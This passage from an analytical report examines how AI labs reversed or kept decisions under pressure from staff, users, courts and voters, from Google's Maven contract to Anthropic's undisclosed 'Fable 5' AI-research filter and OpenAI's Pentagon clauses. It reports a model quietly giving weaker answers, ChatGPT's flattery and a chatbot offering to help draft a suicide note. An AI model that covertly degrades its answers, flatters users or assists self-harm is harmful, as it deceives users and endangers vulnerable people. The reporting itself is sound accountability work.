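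Some of these complaints were about secrecy. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it had for biology. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had interfered. People working on AI safety had the same problem, because much of their work resembles frontier development. Users also could not report false alarms they could not see. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that a lab worried about the pace of progress should stop using its own best model for AI research and let everyone else use it.

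Anthropic reversed its decision late on Wednesday, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic said that from that week, Opus 4.8 would handle the flagged requests, users would see a notice each time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

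*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length Anthropic's explanation that keeping the filter secret had allowed it to be narrower. People who can see when a filter triggers can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible filter has to catch more. Anthropic had wanted to launch quickly with few false alarms, so it chose the hidden version.

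The reversal made the restriction visible, but probably also meant that it affected more people. Anthropic told Goldman to expect more false positives, legitimate requests that the filter blocks by mistake, while it refined the system. One user soon reported on a forum being switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 while trying to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes this to the ban on building competing models, which the company called standard in the industry, and to national security concerns, such as Claude helping foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. The article mistakenly describes the original safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which was the replacement. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category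 of refusals altogether. Anthropic did not meet Howard's demand.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 confirms much of this. A changelog dated 11 June records the switch to visible safeguards, and the revised section describes the same target as before. A later section shows that Anthropic chose the hidden version deliberately, after building prototypes, finding that early ones caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, and interviewing Claude models about the plan. The company had time to foresee the objections, but Lambert suspected that its leaders' view of AI was too narrow for them to do so.

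It is unclear how long the restriction lasted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas and has no separate section on AI development. Anthropic could have dropped the restriction or just described it elsewhere. Anthropic also acted on complaints about over-blocking by a separate biology filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology.

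### Why the labs gave way so quickly

In each case, critics could show exactly what was wrong and which company was responsible by pointing to a clause in a contract, a conversation with ChatGPT or a paragraph on page 13. They didn't have to prove a statistical pattern, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, or trace a harm through several organisations.

The remedies also required little of the companies. OpenAI gave up a power over equity that it said it had never used. It still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and could restore it in a day. Anthropic already had a system for passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and only had to extend it to one more category.

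The critics were also people the companies needed. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, and a recruit who thinks the company might take it back will value the offer less. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and they could switch to a competitor. Fable's critics included researchers who used Claude every day and at least one former employee. Goldman notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch, so this was a bad time to lose customers' trust.

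Three cases chosen for their speed cannot show that these conditions cause quick reversals, but slower disputes give some evidence that they do. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers was just as specific, and publishing the tiers would presumably have been easy. But OpenAI, which doesn't depend on the group for staff or revenue, rejected the complaint. A company's dependence on its critics is not enough by itself, though. Amazon's employees asked it in 2018 to stop selling Rekognition to police, which would have meant giving up customers, and Amazon kept selling it to them for two more years.

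### Whether speed means the concession was small

A sceptic could say that these labs moved quickly because they were giving up very little.

| Decision | Time from exposure to reversal | What the lab gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | About a week | The threat to vested equity and most bans on criticism | Confidentiality rules and mutual agreements |
| The GPT-4o update | Three days to the start of the rollback | The update | Training on user feedback and the final say on launches |
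| Fable 5's hidden restriction | Less than two days | The secrecy | The restriction |

The table partly supports this. Anthropic moved fastest and kept the most. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in a day, but the changes to its launch process that would prevent a repeat took longer and are harder to verify. A quick reversal mostly undoes a decision and leaves in place the process that produced it. Lambert made a similar point on 11 June, crediting Anthropic for the quick change but writing that it did not fully restore the trust the company had broken.

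A concession that is minor for the company can still matter a lot to the people who get it. Former OpenAI employees no longer had to choose between criticising the company and keeping equity that might be worth millions. A researcher using Fable after the reversal could at least switch to another model when Anthropic declined to help. The size of a concession therefore depends on what the critics wanted. Anthropic gave those who objected to Fable's secrecy nearly everything they wanted, but Howard got nothing he had asked for.

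### What happens to labs that disclose

Vox exposed OpenAI's exit terms with the help of former staff and leaked documents, and anyone using ChatGPT could notice the flattery, but critics learned about Fable's hidden restriction because Anthropic had described it. Otherwise they might never have known, since the restriction was meant to affect about one request in 3,300 and the only sign would have been an answer somewhat worse than it could have been. A restriction aimed at so few organisations would be much harder to detect than broader changes, which users do notice. Earlier in 2026, Goldman reports, developers complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it perform worse.

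Another lab could conclude that Anthropic's mistake was writing the paragraph. A lab that introduced the same restriction without saying so would avoid the outcry and keep the narrower filter. The law may not prevent this. California's SB 53 is about catastrophic risks and may not cover a deliberately weak answer about chip design.

Keeping a restriction secret is also risky, because an employee might reveal it later and the lab would then have to explain both the restriction and the cover-up. Critics were also angry about where Anthropic had put the information. The launch announcement mentioned three restrictions, but the fourth appeared only on page 13 of the system card. If critics object to a buried disclosure but accept a prominent one, a lab has a reason to be more open. The reaction to Fable provided only part of that incentive, since many critics would have opposed the restriction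 wherever Anthropic had announced it.

Anthropic's new promise is also difficult to check. Users who see no notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over have to trust that Fable is working at full capability. Current and former staff are the people most likely to know if it isn't. That makes the 2024 changes to exit agreements more important than they might seem, given how little OpenAI and Anthropic gave up. However, the remaining confidentiality rules limit what former staff can reveal.

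## Protests over military contracts

Armies and security services that buy from AI labs may want things that the labs' staff and users object to. Google and OpenAI have both faced protests over such contracts. Google decided in 2018 to let one contract lapse, but it has kept another since 2021. OpenAI kept its contract in 2026 but got the wording changed within days.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse video from its roughly 1,100 drones. The programme, Project Maven, used machine learning to pick out objects in the footage for human analysts to check. The Pentagon wanted to target its strikes on Islamic State more accurately. Google took the work through another contractor, ECS Federal, and the public learned of it only in March 2018, according to The Intercept (2018).

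Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". In the letter, which Global News reprinted, they demanded that Google cancel Maven and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

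Academics backed the Google employees with a letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. The academics feared that military commanders would come to trust the software and reduce or drop human review, and that drones might then kill without human supervision. They also asked Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

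On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Three people told Gizmodo what she said, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces the report.

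Few of the cases since 2018 have such direct evidence of what caused the change. Greene was speaking at an internal meeting, and her remark did not flatter the company. She may have wanted to show unhappy employees that they had been heard, but the timing and size of the protest support her account.

The decision was also fairly easy to carry out. Greene pointed out that the contract had always been for 18 months, so Google only had to let it end. Both letters had asked Google to stop the work early, but it continued for another nine months. Executives had described Maven to staff as a $9 million contract, though The Intercept found that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Greene's division was still competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions.

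On 7 June, Google answered the demand for a policy by publishing its AI Principles. It promised not to build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

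This was a partial concession, since staff had asked for a ban on all warfare technology. The principles might not even have prevented Maven. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), Google had described the project as "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for people to review. An executive who accepted that description could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to analyse images.

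### Google drops the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its list of things it would not build. In *Responsible AI*, the company explained the change by saying that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common principles. It also cited the global competition for leadership in AI, saying it believed democracies should lead and companies should help support national security.

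Under the new principles, Google weighs each project's benefits against its risks and promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also considers whether a customer wants custom-built technology or only what is already widely available.

The argument about competition explains why Google wanted more defence work. The argument about common standards is weaker, because a company can follow common standards and still keep a stricter rule of its own.

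Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) treats the reversal as proof that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law. The group was unsure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when objecting to a project. The new test gives employees much less to cite, since someone who thinks a project is too risky now has to win an argument about whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

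No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers, described the deleted clauses as concessions executives had made to the Maven protest, and called on workers to organise again. By then the campaign had tried for years, without success, to end a different contract.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies objected that the Israeli military could use the service against Palestinians. Pi and colleagues include the protest at Google among the 43 disputes they examine, as an example of staff contesting a system before anyone can show that it has harmed a particular person.

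The Israeli government had prepared for this kind of pressure. In 2021 a lawyer at its finance ministry told reporters that the tender's terms barred the companies from shutting down services because of a boycott or refusing them to particular government bodies. In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported, citing leaked ministry documents, that Google and Amazon could not suspend Israel's access even if Israel broke their terms of service. If these reports are right, Google would have to breach the contract and face the penalties to withdraw, rather than wait for an early expiry date as it had with Maven.

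Google also treated the protesters differently. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California, and the company fired 28 people, saying they had disrupted its workplaces. Fortune (2024) reported that the group No Tech for Apartheid called the firings illegal and promised to keep protesting until Google dropped the contract. The group complained that in three years it had "yet to hear from a single executive about our concerns".

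Google has never said that it wanted to leave Nimbus, and it dismissed protesters and defended the work, so the contract terms may not be why it stayed. But the terms would matter if executives changed their minds, and other governments could ask for the same ones.

### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic already supplied Claude for national security work, but its contract ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new wording, and it refused on 26 February. These dates come from a court's account of the dispute, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply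 Label* (2026).

Commercial data was the main obstacle in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. US agencies can buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to combine these records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites press accounts that Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on this kind of data about Americans. The Pentagon refused, and the talks ended on 27 February.

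OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Sam Altman had contacted the Pentagon the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, while Anthropic was still negotiating, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons.

Critics found that that statement did not match the published extract of the contract. OpenAI's staff disagreed about what the contract covered. One safety researcher said it did not permit analyzing bulk data bought from brokers, while the head of national security partnerships conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". Employees publicly questioned the agreement, and at least one senior employee resigned.

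Users reacted as well. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) published estimates from Sensor Tower, a market research firm:

- US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number. The average daily change over the month before had been 9%.
- From 28 February to 3 March, average daily removals were about three times the level of the previous 30 days.
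- One-star reviews rose 775% on the Saturday.
- US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. On Monday 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

These figures make the loss look larger than it was. Lee gives percentages, not the number of people who removed the app, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but was only 2% lower than a week earlier. The data stop on 3 March, so they cannot show whether the people who left came back.

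OpenAI announced new clauses on 2 March. Altman had asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, and the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a message to employees, which he then made public, Altman wrote that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The criticism almost certainly caused the amendment. OpenAI had defended the original wording over the weekend, and the new clauses dealt with the gap critics had found. Whether staff or customers mattered more is less clear. Altman addressed his explanation to employees first, which suggests he was worried about them, but the removals were rising on the same days.

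### Whether the new wording binds

The extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) show what changed.

| Subject | Original extract, 28 February | After the amendment, 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | The same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
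| Data bought from brokers | No mention | The ban includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | No mention | The department affirmed that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The same |

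Lawyers disagreed about how much the surveillance clauses would prevent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought they looked like a significant improvement. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, agreed that they were better but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". US agencies that spy on foreigners also collect those foreigners' messages with Americans, and describe this as incidental. An agency could make the same argument about Americans whose records turn up in a purchased dataset.

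Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, found other loopholes. Under US surveillance law, "surveillance" may not include analysing data the government has bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could imply watching someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque might be allowed. The clause on purchased data also gives what "the Department understands" the ban to mean, which is weaker than a plain prohibition.

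OpenAI has protections besides the contract's wording. It provides the models only through the cloud, behind filters that it runs, and its engineers work alongside the department's staff. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But the contract allows every lawful use, and Tillipman, quoted in Transformer, asks which provision prevails if a filter blocks something lawful. She has also pointed out that a breach by the government usually does not entitle a contractor to terminate. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

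The Pentagon's behaviour gives the sceptics some support. It broke off talks with Anthropic over a binding promise about commercial data, and three days later accepted a clause about commercial data from OpenAI. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official may have meant that the department was giving up nothing it wanted. The department may instead have made a real concession but preferred to make it to OpenAI, which would fit the same official's accusation that Anthropic was pursuing "personal vendettas".

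### The price of refusing

The government also applied outside pressure, but for fewer limits. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude products they consider a security risk. A lab that kept its limits therefore risked losing business from both the Pentagon and contractors who used its models in work for the department.

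Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on the 2018 law, holding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

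On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

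Other labs could see the risks of refusing before the courts ruled. The anticipation that Bovens describes can also work against critics. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reported that it signed a day after more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, notes that Google could now argue that refusing such terms carried serious legal and business risks, and that several competitors had already accepted them.

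Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's, as far as outsiders can tell. They state that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Bullock also read the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block lawful government uses.

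The protest was smaller than the one in 2018. It had about a thousand signatures by early May, compared with more than 4,000 over Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the journalist this was because layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. She added that after Maven, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

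Pressure from customers could explain why OpenAI amended its contract and Google did not. OpenAI faced a boycott that was visible in daily figures, while Google's agreement attracted far less public attention. Timing could also explain the difference, because Google signed two months later, when the terms were no longer new and Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing them. Two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

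### Which concessions lasted

Google's withdrawal from Maven was permanent only in the sense that Google did not renew the contract when it ended. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google's pledge against weapons covered more than this one contract but was less secure, because Google could delete it without anyone's consent, just as Amazon could end its 2020 halt in sales of face recognition to police. Google kept the pledge while it saw little reason to seek military work and dropped it once executives saw a reason to do so.

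Google may have kept some of its restraint after dropping the pledge. In February 2026 it quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google seems to distinguish between building a specific weapon and selling access to a general model, much as its 2025 principles suggest. But it has published no rule that employees and outsiders can hold it to, and they cannot see what the Pentagon does with the general model on a classified network.

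OpenAI's clauses are in a contract, so it cannot drop them without the Pentagon's agreement. On paper, this makes them harder to remove than Google's pledge. But OpenAI and the Pentagon originally agreed on weaker wording, and if they agreed to change the clauses, the employees and users who forced the amendment might not find out.

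## Lawsuits, regulators and local votes

Google's employees could resign over a military contract and OpenAI's users could delete its app, but neither group could read the full contract or force the company to change it. Courts, regulators and local councils have stronger powers. A court can order a company to pay damages and, before any trial, to hand over internal documents, a process called discovery in the US. A regulator can fine a company or order it to delete data. A council, or voters in a referendum, can refuse the permission a company needs to build.

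These powers can have an effect before anyone uses them, and critics don't always need to win to get a company to change. A company facing a lawsuit will weigh what it would give up by conceding against the damages it might owe, its chance of losing and the embarrassment its own emails might cause.

### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide, and she alleged that the app had caused his death. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

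The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product. The second point mattered because a manufacturer can owe damages when a defect in its product injures someone. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a compilation of court records by an app developer, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress on 20 May 2025 and let the other claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia complained of defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where the complaint concerned ideas expressed in the chats.

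Conway did not decide whether any allegation was true, but she allowed the case to proceed to discovery. The company could also see from her distinction which faults could cost it money. Filtering out harmful sentences, for example, would not have answered a claim about missing age checks.

The dates below put Garcia's case beside the later suit against OpenAI over the death of another teenager, Adam Raine.

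| Date | Pressure | Company response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new safety features for minors |
| 20 May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI, and the *New York Times* reports the case | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including both of these, to explain how they protect children | |
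| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify to the Senate | OpenAI announces software to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28 October 2025 | Two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
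| 7 January 2026 | Garcia and the defendants report a settlement in principle | |

Character.AI first capped minors' chats at two hours a day, then lowered the cap as the November deadline approached. Under-18s could still use its characters to make videos and stories. The first agreement with any of the families came six weeks after the deadline.

Character.AI attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators. As a defendant, it had reason not to credit the lawsuits, but the timing gives its explanation some support. The company had fought Garcia's case for a year and made smaller changes without ending open-ended chat. It then acted within seven weeks of the FTC's orders and the day after the senators proposed their ban. But the lawsuits had helped draw reporters' and legislators' attention to the subject. Probably the families made the issue hard to avoid, and regulators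 and legislators determined when the company acted.

Garcia dropped her case for good on 15 October 2026, as part of what Moen calls a global settlement with many families. The terms are not on the court record. No court has yet found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and whether a chatbot's output is speech remains an open question.

Three days earlier, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré also points to the company's struggle to earn revenue, so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause. A buyer could restore open-ended chat for minors unless a law or the undisclosed settlement prevents it.

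### ChatGPT and the Raine suit

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His family then found that he had confided his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) reports that the chatbot did not encourage him to seek professional help and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI disputes the first point and told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more plaintiffs sued over how ChatGPT had treated users in sensitive situations.

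OpenAI responded on the day the Raines sued, acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promising parental controls. The lawsuit and the *New York Times* story appeared together, so nobody can separate their effects on that promise. The FTC's orders came 16 days later, too late to have caused the promise, though they may have encouraged OpenAI to deliver the controls quickly.

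OpenAI also set up an eight-member expert committee on users' mental well-being. Aaronson and Moreno place this after the FTC inquiry, but OpenAI had said on 2 September, nine days before the FTC issued its orders, that it was assembling such a group. The inquiry may have affected when the committee was ready, but the idea did not come from the inquiry.

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice and image generation. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, though OpenAI then notifies the parent. The age-estimation software, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, is meant to cover teenagers whose parents haven't set up the controls. It uses a person's activity on ChatGPT to estimate whether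 they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings.

### Whether the safeguards work

In October 2025 OpenAI published results for an updated model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. But the company wrote the test and defined the desired behaviour itself.

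That same month, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around the parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. This took no technical skill, though one test cannot show how many teenagers do it. Age estimation could help because it doesn't depend on a linked account, but it needs data on how someone uses ChatGPT before it can estimate their age.

In a broader study in December 2025, Aaronson and Moreno asked older and newer chatbots from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek the same five questions, including what each would do if a user mentioned self-harm. They acknowledge that chatbots can't give verified information about their own systems. A chatbot that describes the right procedure may still fail to follow it late in a long conversation, which is where OpenAI had identified the problem. More usefully, Aaronson and Moreno found that the companies'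 technical reports said little about protecting individual users, and that none of the companies' websites identified who was accountable for responsible behaviour.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Moen notes that these suits rely on consumer-protection law and that no court has ruled on any of them. A state that settles can demand product changes for all its residents, which could give these suits an advantage over the families' suits.

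### Anthropic's pirated books

Unlike the Character.AI families, the authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 obtained a ruling based on evidence from inside the company. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup called training Claude on books "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. He held that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

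Internal records cited in the ruling show that Anthropic had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024, about six months before the authors sued, it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books another way. The move to purchased books therefore began before their suit, apparently because of the risk of one like it. Without the records produced in discovery, outsiders would probably have credited the lawsuit with the change.

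In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent other copyright owners whose books were in the pirated files. The eventual list contained about 482,000 works. US law sets damages between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which gave a possible range of:

482,000 × $750 ≈ $0.36 billion, to 482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

Anthropic told an appeals court that a claim of this size put it under great pressure to settle. On 5 September it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work. It had announced $13 billion in new investment three days earlier, so it could afford the payment, but an award near the top of the range would have ruined the company.

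The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of them, within 30 days of final judgment. Outsiders have no direct way to confirm that every copy is gone. The requirement does not cover models, so Anthropic did not have to withdraw or retrain Claude. The settlement covers only past conduct and listed books. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training and leaves authors free to sue over what Claude writes.

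The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's decision on training, so authors who wanted a say in whether AI companies train on their work were left with a ruling against them.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

The Clearview AI case shows how much of this depended on a court's reach. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 for collecting images of people's faces from the internet, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting their residents' data and delete what it had. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring its order.

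Clearview has no assets in the European Union, as Pi and colleagues note, and was not paying its first French fine, so a second put little pressure on it. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which might at least affect where they could travel.

Clearview largely ignored four national regulators, but it made concessions where a court could enforce them. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the ACLU had brought under an Illinois privacy law. It agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, but kept its police customers.

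### Data centres on the ballot

Clearview could collect photos of Europeans' faces from New York, but a company that wants to build a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a local permit. Opponents can block the project at a planning meeting or in a referendum without proving that anyone has broken the law.

They used that power widely in 2026. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* cites an analysis by the research group Data Center Watch that found opposition had delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The number of organised opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states. The $130 billion combines cancelled projects with ones that may only be late, so it does not measure lost construction.

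Residents object to data centres because of higher electricity bills, noise, water use and tax breaks for developers. According to Platformer, the complaints about water are often overstated, but the effects on bills and local budgets are real. In a Gallup poll in May, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters decided 41 local measures on data centre development. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

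| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, mostly on large sites | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Defeated rezonings, a land-use change and terms for negotiating with a developer | 6 |
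| Defeated a proposed review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The measures also tended to appear where people had already organised or a company had proposed a site, so they are not a sample of national opinion. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 in Ohio, more than half the total, and cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

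Some votes had immediate consequences. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, reports that the mayor of Hubbard, Ohio, declared a proposed 300-megawatt project dead after a ban won 76% of the vote. Sunbury, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, banned sites above 25 megawatts by 79% to 21%. Perry did not ban anything, but 87% of voters there chose to require large developers seeking tax breaks to provide financial guarantees and meet noise limits. Gioino concludes that voters wanted to set conditions on construction, not stop it. That fits most of the measures, but not the five full bans.

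### OpenAI's pledges two days later

On 5 November OpenAI published its National Community Compact, which the company's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* presents as a set of commitments to the places where it builds. OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and related infrastructure for future US campuses that it owns and operates. It also promised to provide financial assurances before major spending begins, so that other customers don't pay if it delays or cancels a project. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) lists further promises, including published figures for each site's water and electricity use, independent noise studies and annual progress reports.

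The company also said it would not require public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements as a condition of talks. Such agreements had been a grievance at its own planned site in Effingham County, Georgia. In July, the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* described how years of land deals, zoning decisions and nondisclosure agreements had shaped the project. The pledge has an exception for security, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive" information. A developer could call many details of a site competitively sensitive before it buys the land, which is when residents most want to know them.

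Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, linked the compact to the election. He said that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). But OpenAI told Gioino that the compact had been in the works for months and mostly put in writing what the company was already doing.

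The record favours the second account. OpenAI had made community pledges for Stargate, its data-centre programme, in January, and later made more specific ones in Georgia and Ohio. In August, Governor Greg Abbott announced that OpenAI would comply with Texas's standards for data centres, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026). The company could hardly have written a detailed compact and an accompanying policy blueprint in two days. The vote may have influenced the publication date and Lehane's wording, but the opposition that had been delaying projects all year better explains the promises.

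OpenAI still has reason to worry about permits. The incoming governors of Texas and Georgia have both called for a pause in data-centre development (Gil, 2026, *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*).

### Signs of delivery

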